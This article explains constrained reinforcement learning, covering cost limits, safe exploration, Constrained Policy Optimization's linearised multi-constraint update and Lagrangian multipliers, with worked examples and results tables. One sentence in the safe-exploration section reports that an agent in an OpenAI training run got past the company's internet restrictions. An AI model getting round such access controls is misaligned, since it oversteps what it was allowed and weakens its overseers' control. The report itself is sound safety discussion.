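# Reinforcement learning under several safety constraints: linearised updates, local optima and safe exploration

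## What does it mean to train an agent under several safety constraints at once?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. For a self-driving car, the state might be a camera image, the current speed and the battery charge, the actions steering and working the pedals, and the reward the distance covered since the last step. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) calls the method suitable for tasks such as chess, where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not.

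The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The rule is usually a neural network, so a long list of numbers, the parameters $\theta$, fixes the behaviour. The agent tries to maximise the return of its policy,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\gamma^3R_3+\cdots\big].$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward $R$ at step $t$ of a trip (a trajectory), counting from zero, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over all the trips the policy could produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

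To improve the policy, the agent changes $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient of $J$, which lists how fast the return rises as each parameter increases. The agent estimates the gradient from the trips it has just made, takes a small step along it, then makes more trips with the new policy and repeats the process. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current policy, and this limitation causes much of the difficulty in constrained learning.

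### One reward, several costs

A car that earns reward for distance will speed whenever speeding covers more ground. The obvious fix is to subtract a fixed penalty for each offence, but then everything hangs on guessing the size of the penalty. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps reward and safety apart. ("Markov decision process" is the textbook name for the set-up above, in which the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.) A CMDP has the one reward and, besides it, $m$ cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ with limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. Each cost has its own expected discounted sum $J_{C_i}(\pi)$, which is the formula for the return with $C_i$ in place of $R$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, pose the problem in this form:

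$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i=1,\dots,m.$$

A vehicle, for example, may have limits on speed, lane departure and energy. For speed, *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing learning methods on driving tasks, assigns a cost of 1 to every step at which the vehicle exceeds 1.5 metres per second and 0 to every other step, so the undiscounted sum is the number of steps spent speeding. Speeds of 1.6 and 5 metres per second therefore have the same cost, which a designer may not want. The lane cost can be the distance from the centre of the lane. The energy cost is the charge the motor draws, and the limit is the charge the battery holds, an example that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also use.

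The slack of a constraint is its limit minus the policy's current cost, $d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi)$. It is negative when the policy violates the constraint. A policy is feasible if no constraint has negative slack, so a single violation makes it infeasible, however much slack the other constraints have.

Slacks can be calculated from a small experiment in *CRLLK*, where Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated miniature car to cover distance around a loop. The limits were an average deviation from the lane centre of 0.5 decimetres and 0.02 expected collisions per episode. They compared a constrained learner, which adjusts the weight of each cost as it goes, with an ordinary one that has a fixed reward. The figures are averages over 100 test episodes and two random seeds, and each slack is the difference between the limit and the measured cost.

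| Learner | Lane deviation | Lane slack | Collisions | Collision slack | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, discrete actions | 0.66 | −0.16 | 0.17 | −0.15 | 69.0 |
| Constrained, continuous actions | 0.31 | +0.19 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 62.4 |
| Fixed reward, discrete actions | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.38 | −0.36 | 46.6 |
| Fixed reward, continuous actions | 1.04 | −0.54 | 0.34 | −0.32 | 51.3 |

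The constrained learners did better in every column, although the distance comparison is uncertain because there were two seeds and one of the distances had a spread of ±22. None of the four policies satisfies all the constraints. The continuous-action version stayed well within its lane limit but still collided too often. Gao and colleagues loosened the lane limit from 0.5 to 0.75 for the discrete version because under the tighter limit the car turned more, strayed less and covered less ground.

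When a limit applies to an expected sum, the best policy may be random and may exceed the limit on individual trips. Suppose a shortcut earns a return of 10 at a cost of 10, the long way round earns 5 at no cost, and the limit is 4. Always taking the shortcut is infeasible, and always taking the long way earns 5. Choosing the shortcut at random 40% of the time has an expected cost of 4 and an expected return of 7, and no policy for this problem does better. Each trip by the shortcut costs two and a half times the limit, but the policy is feasible because the limit applies only to the expected cost. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that some CMDPs have only random optimal policies, whereas a problem without constraints always has a deterministic one.

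### What exactly has to stay under the limit

Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish between limits on the expected sum of a cost, limits that apply at every step, and limits on the probability or the tail of bad outcomes.

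A limit on the expected sum of costs can allow dangerous steps that a limit on each step would rule out. Suppose a car drives through a 50 km/h zone in trips of 50 steps. The cost of a step is the number of km/h above 50, there is no discounting, and the expected sum must not exceed 60. One policy drives at 51 throughout, for a sum of 50. Another drives at 50 for 47 steps and at 70 for the other three, for a sum of 60. Both are feasible. If we instead limit the cost of each step, so that $C(s_t,a_t)\le 5$ for every $t$, the first policy is still feasible, but the second exceeds the limit by 15 km/h on three steps. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) considers each step separately for this reason.

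A third policy never exceeds 50 on 98 trips out of 100, and on the other two it drives at 110 from start to finish. Those two trips have a total of 3,000 each, so the average is again 60 and the policy is feasible under the expected-sum limit. A chance constraint that allows at most 1% of trips to have a total above 60 rules out this policy, because 2% of its trips do. So does a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains as the expected loss in the worst given percentage of cases. Over the worst 5% of trips, this policy averages 1,200.

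A limit on an expected sum of costs can sometimes give a stricter guarantee if the cost is chosen well. Let the cost be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in one at each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. So, as Wachi and colleagues show, a limit of 0.01 on the expected sum also keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below 0.01. But the limit on the sum can needlessly rule out behaviour that already meets the limit on the probability. For example, a car that enters an unsafe state on one trip in 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps has a 0.001 probability of being unsafe on a trip, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05.

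*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the tolerance into the cost. For trips of $T+1$ steps and a permitted probability $\delta$, an unsafe step costs $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and a safe one costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. If the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. This guarantee is exact only without discounting. With $\gamma<1$ it can weaken by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which is negligible only for trips much shorter than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. A tighter constraint restores the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious.

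A hard limit on the total cost of every trip can also be turned into a limit on each step. Such a limit is useful for energy, since a battery that suffices for the average trip will strand the car on many of the others. Wachi and colleagues keep a running record of the remaining budget. As long as costs are never negative, a trip stays within its total limit exactly when no step uses more than the budget that remains.

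Wachi and colleagues expect formulations that demand safety with certainty to give safer behaviour but usually lower reward. Most of the well-known algorithms use the expected sum instead, largely because $J_{C_i}$ has the same form as $J$, so the same methods for estimating a return and its gradient work for both. When a paper in this field calls a policy "safe", it often means safe on average over trips. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about this. Its theorem holds "with high probability" over the randomness of the learning process, but it guarantees only an expected cost, so an individual run may exceed the limit.

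### Safe at the end, or safe all along

A learner produces a long series of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ during training. One can require only that the last policy be feasible or, as Vignola and colleagues do, that $J_C(\pi_n)\le d$ for every $n$, which is the usual meaning of safe exploration. The second requirement is far harder to meet, because an agent that learns by trial and error ordinarily discovers that an action incurs a cost by taking it. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, with the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having any.

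Unsafe behaviour during training matters little if the training takes place in a faithful simulator, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data also avoids the problem, since the agent does nothing in the world until it has finished training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that most training happens in simulation, but they expected the difficulty of simulating things like human behaviour to push it into the real world, where a robot must not injure people while it explores. The concern also applies to agents that aren't robots. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in one of its training runs had got past the company's internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

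The usual way of scoring algorithms hides the difference. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare the return and cost of the final policy. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and two learners both finish at 20, but one averaged 22 during training and the other averaged 80. Such a benchmark would rate them equally safe. Average cost over the whole of training separates them, but it still allows low costs early in training to offset high costs later. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) avoids this by adding up only the amounts by which costs exceed the limit, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones.

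Few methods that limit an expected sum guarantee safety during training. In the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, only two methods of this kind that learn by interacting with the environment have a guarantee both during training and after convergence: DOPE, and a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues that limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The same table lists no safety guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization, although Achiam and colleagues present it as the first general-purpose method with guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". This disagreement probably comes from the gap between their theoretical update and the approximation that a computer can run. Safety during training also requires some prior knowledge, because without it, Vignola and colleagues note, nobody can certify any policy as safe. The learner therefore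 has to start from at least one policy that is known to be safe.

### Two ways to go wrong

Constraints that share one set of parameters can interfere. Suppose $\theta$ has two entries, how firmly the car steers back to the centre of its lane and how fast it cruises. Let the gradient of the lane cost be $(-2,1)$ and that of the energy cost be $(1,1)$. Firmer steering then reduces drift but uses more power, and higher speed raises both costs. A step of size 0.1 against the lane gradient changes the parameters by $(0.2,-0.1)$, which lowers the lane cost by about 0.5 and raises the energy cost by about 0.1. If the energy cost was only 0.05 below its limit, the step meant to reduce the lane cost has violated the energy constraint. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) cites such conflicts between gradients as a reason to abandon this style of update when there are several constraints, and trains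 a sequence model on recorded data instead.

The other difficulty is that a feasible policy may be a poor one. A parked car meets all three limits, since it never speeds, leaves its lane or uses energy, but it makes no progress. We want the global optimum, the feasible policy with the highest return. A learner that follows gradients can at best identify a local optimum, a feasible policy that no nearby feasible policy beats. Suppose the car has learned to drive slowly along back streets, but the ring road would be twice as fast. A car that has only partly learned to merge drifts out of its lane and saves no time, so every small change towards using the ring road makes the policy worse, and the learner keeps to the back streets.

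For small problems with known dynamics, linear programming finds the best constrained policy, because return and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action. This doesn't carry over to neural network policies, because return and costs are not linear in the network's parameters. Safe exploration adds another obstacle. A learner that may only try policies it can already show to be safe must expand that set as it learns, and Vignola and colleagues warn that the set may never grow enough to include the best policy.

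## How are several constraints linearised and combined into one policy update?

At every update, a learner with several limits must change its parameters to raise the return while keeping each cost within its limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, solves a simplified version of this problem. The return and the costs are nearly linear in the parameters close to the current policy, so CPO uses linear approximations of them, which make the problem much easier to solve. Work from 2026 still uses this construction almost unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents it with a single cost, and *CSPO* (2026) restates it when describing related algorithms. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term to the cost and keeps the rest.

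### Judging a new policy from the old one's trips

Running every candidate policy to measure its cost would be slow and could be unsafe, so CPO evaluates candidates using trips that the current policy $\pi_k$ has already made.

The policy update relies on the advantage function $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, which measures how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. If a car's expected return from a junction is 10 under $\pi$, but 12 if it brakes first and then follows $\pi$, braking has an advantage of 2 there. In every state, the advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$. Each cost has its own advantage function $A_{C_i}^{\pi}$, for which positive values are bad because they mean a higher expected cost.

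Advantages add up to differences in return. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the return that $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. The advantage of an action is then the expected value of $R+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. Now let another policy $\pi'$ make a trip, and add up the discounted advantages along it. The $V^{\pi}(s')$ of each step cancels the $V^{\pi}(s)$ of the following step, which leaves the rewards minus the value of the starting state. On average, therefore,

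$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi'$ visits each state. The equation is exact, but $d^{\pi'}$ is unknown until $\pi'$ has run. CPO replaces it with the frequency for the current policy, which the recorded trips supply. The result for each cost is an estimate called a surrogate:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi_k)+\frac{\sum_s d^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A_{C_i}^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

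The recorded actions came from $\pi_k$, so CPO weights each one by $\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

The surrogate accounts for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states they lead to. A car that accelerates harder will reach the next bend at a higher speed, yet the surrogate still uses the speeds at which the old policy arrived. When $\pi=\pi_k$, the surrogate has the correct value and gradient, so its error is negligible for very small policy changes and grows as the change gets larger.

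For this reason, CPO limits the size of the change. It measures the change in state $s$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$, and requires the average over states to be at most a small number $\delta$. The policies that satisfy this limit make up the trust region. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$, which lets a policy that turns left or right with equal probability move to about 57% and 43%. The shift can be larger in some states if it is smaller in others, because the limit applies to the average.

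### The small problem inside each update

Each CPO update maximises the surrogate for the return while keeping every surrogate cost within its limit and the new policy within the trust region. Even this problem is impractical to solve exactly for a neural network, because all these functions are nonlinear in the parameters. CPO therefore replaces each function with a simpler approximation that is accurate near the current parameters, $\theta_k$.

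Let $x=\theta-\theta_k$ be the proposed step. To first order, the return changes by $g^{\top}x$ and cost $i$ by $b_i^{\top}x$, where $g$ and $b_i$ are their gradients. The KL divergence between the old and new policies has its minimum of zero at $x=0$, so its gradient there is zero and a linear approximation would not limit the step size. It is therefore expanded to second order, as $\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx$, where $H$ is the Fisher matrix. The trust region bounds this quantity, so it allows much smaller changes to parameters that strongly influence the action probabilities than to those with a weak influence.

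Let $u_i=d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi_k)$ be the slack of constraint $i$. The update then becomes

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i^{\top}x\le u_i\;\;(i=1,\dots,m),\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters. Each linearised constraint excludes everything beyond a flat boundary, and the best step goes to the remaining point furthest in the direction of $g$. The remaining set is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), so the linearised problem has no inferior local optima, although the original problem may still have many.

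The ant and humanoid policies in the CPO experiments had thousands of parameters, and solving for all of them directly would be expensive. CPO attaches a multiplier $\nu_i\ge0$ to each constraint and a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the trust region, and combines everything into one expression:

$$g^{\top}x-\sum_i\nu_i\,(b_i^{\top}x-u_i)-\lambda\big(\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx-\delta\big).$$

For fixed multipliers with $\lambda>0$, setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives the best step:

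$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}\Big(g-\sum_i\nu_i b_i\Big).$$

Substituting this step back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, which is called the dual:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\nu\ge0}\;\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(g-\sum_i\nu_ib_i\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\Big(g-\sum_i\nu_ib_i\Big)+\sum_i\nu_iu_i+\lambda\delta.$$

The dual has only $m+1$ unknowns, however large the network. Its minimum equals the best gain in the original small problem, provided that some step strictly satisfies all the constraints. The paper prints the dual's last term as $\lambda\delta/2$, which would be right for a trust region written as $x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$. Implementing the printed version gives steps that are too short by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$.

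The formula for $x$ always gives a combination of the vectors $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b_i$, called natural gradients. Lim and Yoo (2026) prove in *LOCU* that some optimal step always has this form. CPO never computes $H^{-1}$ itself. For the humanoid policy, which has about 9,000 parameters, $H$ has some 80 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates each natural gradient by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$, so each additional constraint requires one more run of this method.

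### Two constraints that are harmless alone

As an example of how two constraints interact, suppose the policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.5$, so the step has length at most 1. The return increases with the first parameter only, so $g=(1,0)$. The cost gradients are $b_1=(1,1)$ and $b_2=(1,-1)$, and each constraint has a slack of 0.2.

With no constraints, the best step is $(1,0)$, which gains 1 but raises both costs by 1, five times the slack. If only the first constraint applies, the agent can satisfy it by also reducing the second parameter. The step $(0.8,-0.6)$ has length 1, raises the first cost by exactly the slack of 0.2, and gains 0.8. If only the second constraint applies, the mirror-image step $(0.8,0.6)$ gains the same amount.

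When both constraints apply, the step $(0.8,-0.6)$ is not allowed because it would raise the second cost by 1.4, and $(0.8,0.6)$ is not allowed because it would raise the first cost by the same amount. Adding the inequalities $x_1+x_2\le0.2$ and $x_1-x_2\le0.2$ gives $x_1\le0.2$, so the best step is $(0.2,0)$. Each constraint alone reduces the gain by 0.2, but together they reduce it by 0.8.

| Constraints in force | Best step with slack 0.2 | Gain | Gain with zero slack |
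|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First only | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Second only | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Both | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |

For the cases with one constraint, the multipliers have a closed form that Achiam and colleagues derive and use in all their experiments. It needs only the three numbers $q=g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, $r=g^{\top}H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^{\top}H^{-1}b$, here 1, 1 and 2. When both the constraint and the trust region bind,

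$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-u^2/s}}\approx0.71,\qquad \nu=\frac{r-\lambda u}{s}\approx0.43.$$

Putting these values into the update formula gives $(0.8,-0.6)$ for the first constraint. The multiplier also measures how much the gain would rise if the limit were loosened, which is about 0.0043 for a loosening of 0.01.

In the two-constraint cases, however, the step $(0.2,0)$ is well inside the trust region, so the limit on step length has no effect and its multiplier $\lambda$ is zero. Both constraint multipliers are 0.5, so $g-\nu_1b_1-\nu_2b_2$ is also zero. The update formula then divides zero by zero and does not apply. A program must instead find the step from the constraints that bind, here by solving $x_1+x_2=0.2$ and $x_1-x_2=0.2$.

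A large network seldom produces this case exactly, because it can usually raise the return in some direction without changing the constrained costs. Suppose the example had a third parameter that affects neither cost and adds a component of 0.1 to $g$. The best step would then be about $(0.2,0,0.98)$, with a gain of 0.30, and the formula would work again with $\lambda\approx0.10$. But dividing by such a small $\lambda$ magnifies errors in the constraint multipliers. If the two multipliers were too low by 0.05 in total, the first component of the step would be 0.69 instead of 0.2, and the step would break both limits.

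With zero slack and both constraints in force, the two-parameter policy cannot improve to first order. The reward gradient is half of $b_1$ plus half of $b_2$, so any small change that raises the return also raises at least one of the costs. The policy is at a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, a feasible point where the gradients of the binding constraints balance the reward gradient. CPO makes no further change there, even if a much better feasible policy exists some distance away.

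### Checking the step, and recovering from a bad one

The proposed step solves the simplified problem, so it may still violate the curved surrogate constraints. CPO therefore checks it with a backtracking line search, which starts with the full step and evaluates the surrogate constraints and the KL divergence on the recorded trips. If the step fails, CPO multiplies its length by a fixed number below 1 and tries again, up to a set number of times.

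A line search can shorten a step but cannot change its direction. If CPO had ignored the second constraint in the example and proposed $(0.8,-0.6)$, the line search would have had to shrink the step to a seventh of its length to satisfy that constraint. The gain would then be about 0.11, compared with 0.2 for the step that accounts for both constraints.

The line search also uses the same trips as the step it checks. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) list three sources of error in CPO: the limited sample of trips, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of $H$. The line search evaluates the surrogates themselves, so it can reject a bad step caused by the second or third source, but it cannot detect errors already in the sample or errors that arise because the new policy visits different states. Their method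 avoids the second and third sources by first solving for the best action probabilities and then training the network to match them.

Errors of these kinds sometimes leave the learner with a policy that violates a constraint. The slack $u$ is then negative, and the next step has to lower the cost by at least $|u|$. Within the trust region, the largest reduction that the linear model allows is $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$. If that is enough, CPO solves the ordinary problem and often raises the return at the same time. If it isn't, no step satisfies the constraint, and CPO takes a recovery step:

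$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The recovery step uses the whole trust region to lower the cost, regardless of the effect on the return. In the example, one update can reduce the first cost by at most about 1.41, so a violation of 1 needs no recovery step. If the violation is 2, the recovery step $(-0.71,-0.71)$ lowers the return by 0.71 and leaves a violation of 0.59 for the next update.

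If both constraints are violated, the agent can reduce both at once by at most 1. The recovery formula handles a single violated constraint, and methods such as LOCU try to extend recovery to several. Zhang and colleagues add that recovery is often difficult in practice and wastes the samples used for the bad update.

### How far a step can overshoot

Achiam and colleagues do derive an update that guarantees safety, but CPO is a looser version of it. The guaranteed update adds a safety margin to each surrogate cost and subtracts a similar one from the return. If the first policy is feasible, then so is every later one, and the return never falls. The margin for cost $i$ is

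$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. To find $\epsilon_i$, take the new policy's average cost advantage in each state, measured against the old policy, and pick the largest absolute value.

This margin makes the steps extremely short. If $\gamma=0.995$, as in the CPO experiments, and we assume $\epsilon_i=0.1$ and a slack of 1, a step that does not lower the cost must keep the KL divergence below about $3\times10^{-8}$. CPO's own KL limit of 0.01 allows steps more than 500 times as long.

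CPO drops the margins and relies on the trust region instead. As a result, a new policy can exceed its limit, but only by an amount that the same inequality bounds:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi_{k+1})\le d_i+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, the last term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_i$. A cost of at most 1 per step has a discounted sum of at most $1/(1-\gamma)=200$. So if $\epsilon_i$ is more than about 0.035, the bound rules out nothing for such a cost.

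Most of the bound's looseness comes from the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$. A slightly different action can lead to a different state, the difference can persist for the rest of the trip, and the bound assumes that every such difference does the most harm possible. The definition of $\epsilon_i$ also loosens the bound, because it uses the worst state, even if the policy almost never visits it. But $\epsilon_i$ is zero when the policy stays the same and shrinks as the policy change gets smaller, so very small steps are safer than the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}$ alone implies.

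The bound also assumes an idealised learner. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapt it for their own method and note that neither version accounts for errors in estimating advantages and expected costs. The bound further assumes that the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraints exactly, which a recovery step does not guarantee.

The bound on each cost's worst-case overshoot does not depend on the number of constraints. Adding a constraint can still reduce the gain from an update, which bounds on violations do not measure. In the worked example, the second constraint reduced the gain from 0.8 to 0.2.

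### What the CPO experiments tested

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns more reward the faster it runs around a large circle and the closer it stays to the circle's edge. It incurs a cost of 1 at every step outside a strip that is much narrower than the circle. For the ant, a four-legged robot, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages the agent from leaving the strip. In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

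A point mass and an ant were trained on both Circle and Gather, and a simple humanoid was trained on Circle only. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience. The researchers ran five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other agents.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with primal-dual training, which adjusts the constraint's multiplier slightly after each update, while CPO recalculates it from scratch every time. Both methods used the same trust region and line search. The paper also tested TRPO, the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO extends. TRPO broke the limits in every environment, so the constraints did restrict how much reward the agents could get.

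CPO approximately enforced the constraint in all five environments, and for the point mass it held the cost almost exactly at the limit. Primal-dual training usually ended with a feasible policy but often exceeded the limit during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed close to the limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then rose sharply because the multiplier increased too slowly. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could reduce its return substantially.

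The result is less clear-cut because the researchers limited a "shaped" cost in every environment except Point-Gather, and their main comparison plots this cost. The shaped cost adds a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO without this extra term was nearly within the limit, and adding the term removed almost all of the remaining error.

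CPO also needed some tuning to stay safe. For the ant and the humanoid, a poor value for one setting of the advantage estimator caused the cost gradient to be greatly overestimated, and the algorithm then took unsafe steps. This was probably because an overestimated gradient makes a small correction look sufficient when the policy is over its limit. Searching over three values of the setting solved the problem.

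Another experiment compared CPO with training under a fixed penalty. In Ant-Circle, ants trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 earned high rewards but incurred very high costs. Raising the coefficient to 5 was enough to keep the cost low, but those ants never learned to earn any reward.

The primal-dual run suggests why a fixed coefficient is hard to choose. An ant that can barely move has little to gain by leaving the strip, so a small penalty is enough to keep it inside, but the same penalty is too weak once the ant can run. A penalty large enough for a running ant may discourage an ant early in training from moving at all. CPO recalculates the multiplier at every update, so it can adjust the penalty as the ant improves.

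### Whether the approximations hold up

Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO earned the highest return of the methods compared in two of the four tasks, PointGoal and PointCircle, but it exceeded the cost limit in all four. Its high returns are therefore hard to interpret, because a policy that exceeds its limit has more freedom to earn reward. The paper attributes the violations to approximation errors. Ray, Achiam and Amodei had reported the same problem in 2019, and Achiam was the lead author of the original CPO paper.

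Tangri and Calliess applied CPO to a harder constraint, which required the probability that a trip's total cost exceeds a limit to stay below 2%. They assigned each trip a cost of 1 if its total exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. Their own method, Canary, keeps CPO's update but replaces this 0-or-1 cost with two smoother constraints. One limits the mean cost. The other uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using the cost's mean and variance. For a 2% threshold, this constraint requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

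The experiments used 30 seeds on each of three tasks. EcoAnt is an ant with a limited battery, PointGoal sends a point robot to a target among hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives averages over the second half of training, and a run counts as safe if its average probability of a high-cost trajectory was at most 2%.

| Task | CPO: probability | CPO: safe runs | CPO: return | Canary: probability | Canary: safe runs | Canary: return |
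|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.0% | 0% | 203 | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

CPO performed poorly in large part because the cost was all-or-nothing. When only 2% of trips are expensive, the rest give no information about what makes a trip expensive, so the estimates of the cost and its gradient are very noisy. The comparison is weaker evidence of how CPO performs with an ordinary cost that most trips incur.

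Canary was much safer but earned far less reward, partly because Cantelli's inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution of costs. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run still settled outside the Cantelli constraint, which required a distance of seven standard deviations between the mean cost and the limit. The median distance was 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Most of these runs were safe only because the constraint was stricter than necessary.

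Canary linearises two constraints in one update, but it calculates both from the same cost, so it offers little evidence about how separate constraints interact. The original experiments by Achiam and colleagues offer even less. Their theory covers any number of constraints, but every experiment used only one, with the closed-form solution and recovery step for that case. They never tested the dual problem with several constraint multipliers. Nine years later, Lim and Yoo observe that researchers still commonly propose and evaluate such methods with one constraint.

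## Can the constraints be merged into one weighted score instead?

A learner can also subtract every cost from the return, each with its own weight, and maximise the resulting score as if there were no constraints. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. The difficulty is choosing the weights, as the fixed penalties in Ant-Circle showed. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weights during training. With one multiplier $\nu_i$ per constraint, its score is

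$$\mathcal L(\pi,\nu)=J(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nu_i\,\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),\qquad \nu_i\ge 0.$$

The bracket is the excess, which is the slack with the opposite sign. After each batch of trips, the learner measures the costs and changes every multiplier in proportion to its excess:

$$\nu_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu_i+K\,(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i)\big).$$

Each constraint's multiplier rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is met, but never below zero. The learner then takes a gradient step on the score and collects new trips. Unlike the multipliers CPO calculates afresh at each update, these start from their previous values, so they take time to rise and fall.

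### Two multipliers that arrive late

The car with two parameters, steering firmness and speed, shows the effect of this delay. Its lane cost has the gradient $(-2,1)$ and its energy cost $(1,1)$. Suppose the return rises one for one with speed, both costs start 0.2 below their limits, the policy's step size is 0.2 and $K=0.5$. The best feasible policy then raises speed by 0.2 and leaves the steering unchanged. Multipliers of 0.33 for the lane and 0.67 for energy would hold the car there, because the weighted cost gradients would cancel the reward gradient, but both multipliers start at zero.

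| Policy steps taken | Change in speed | Lane excess | Lane multiplier | Energy excess | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 1.42 |
| 10 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.39 | −0.35 | 1.19 |
| 12 | −0.23 | 0.00 | 0.41 | −0.64 | 0.60 |
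| 14 | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.27 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
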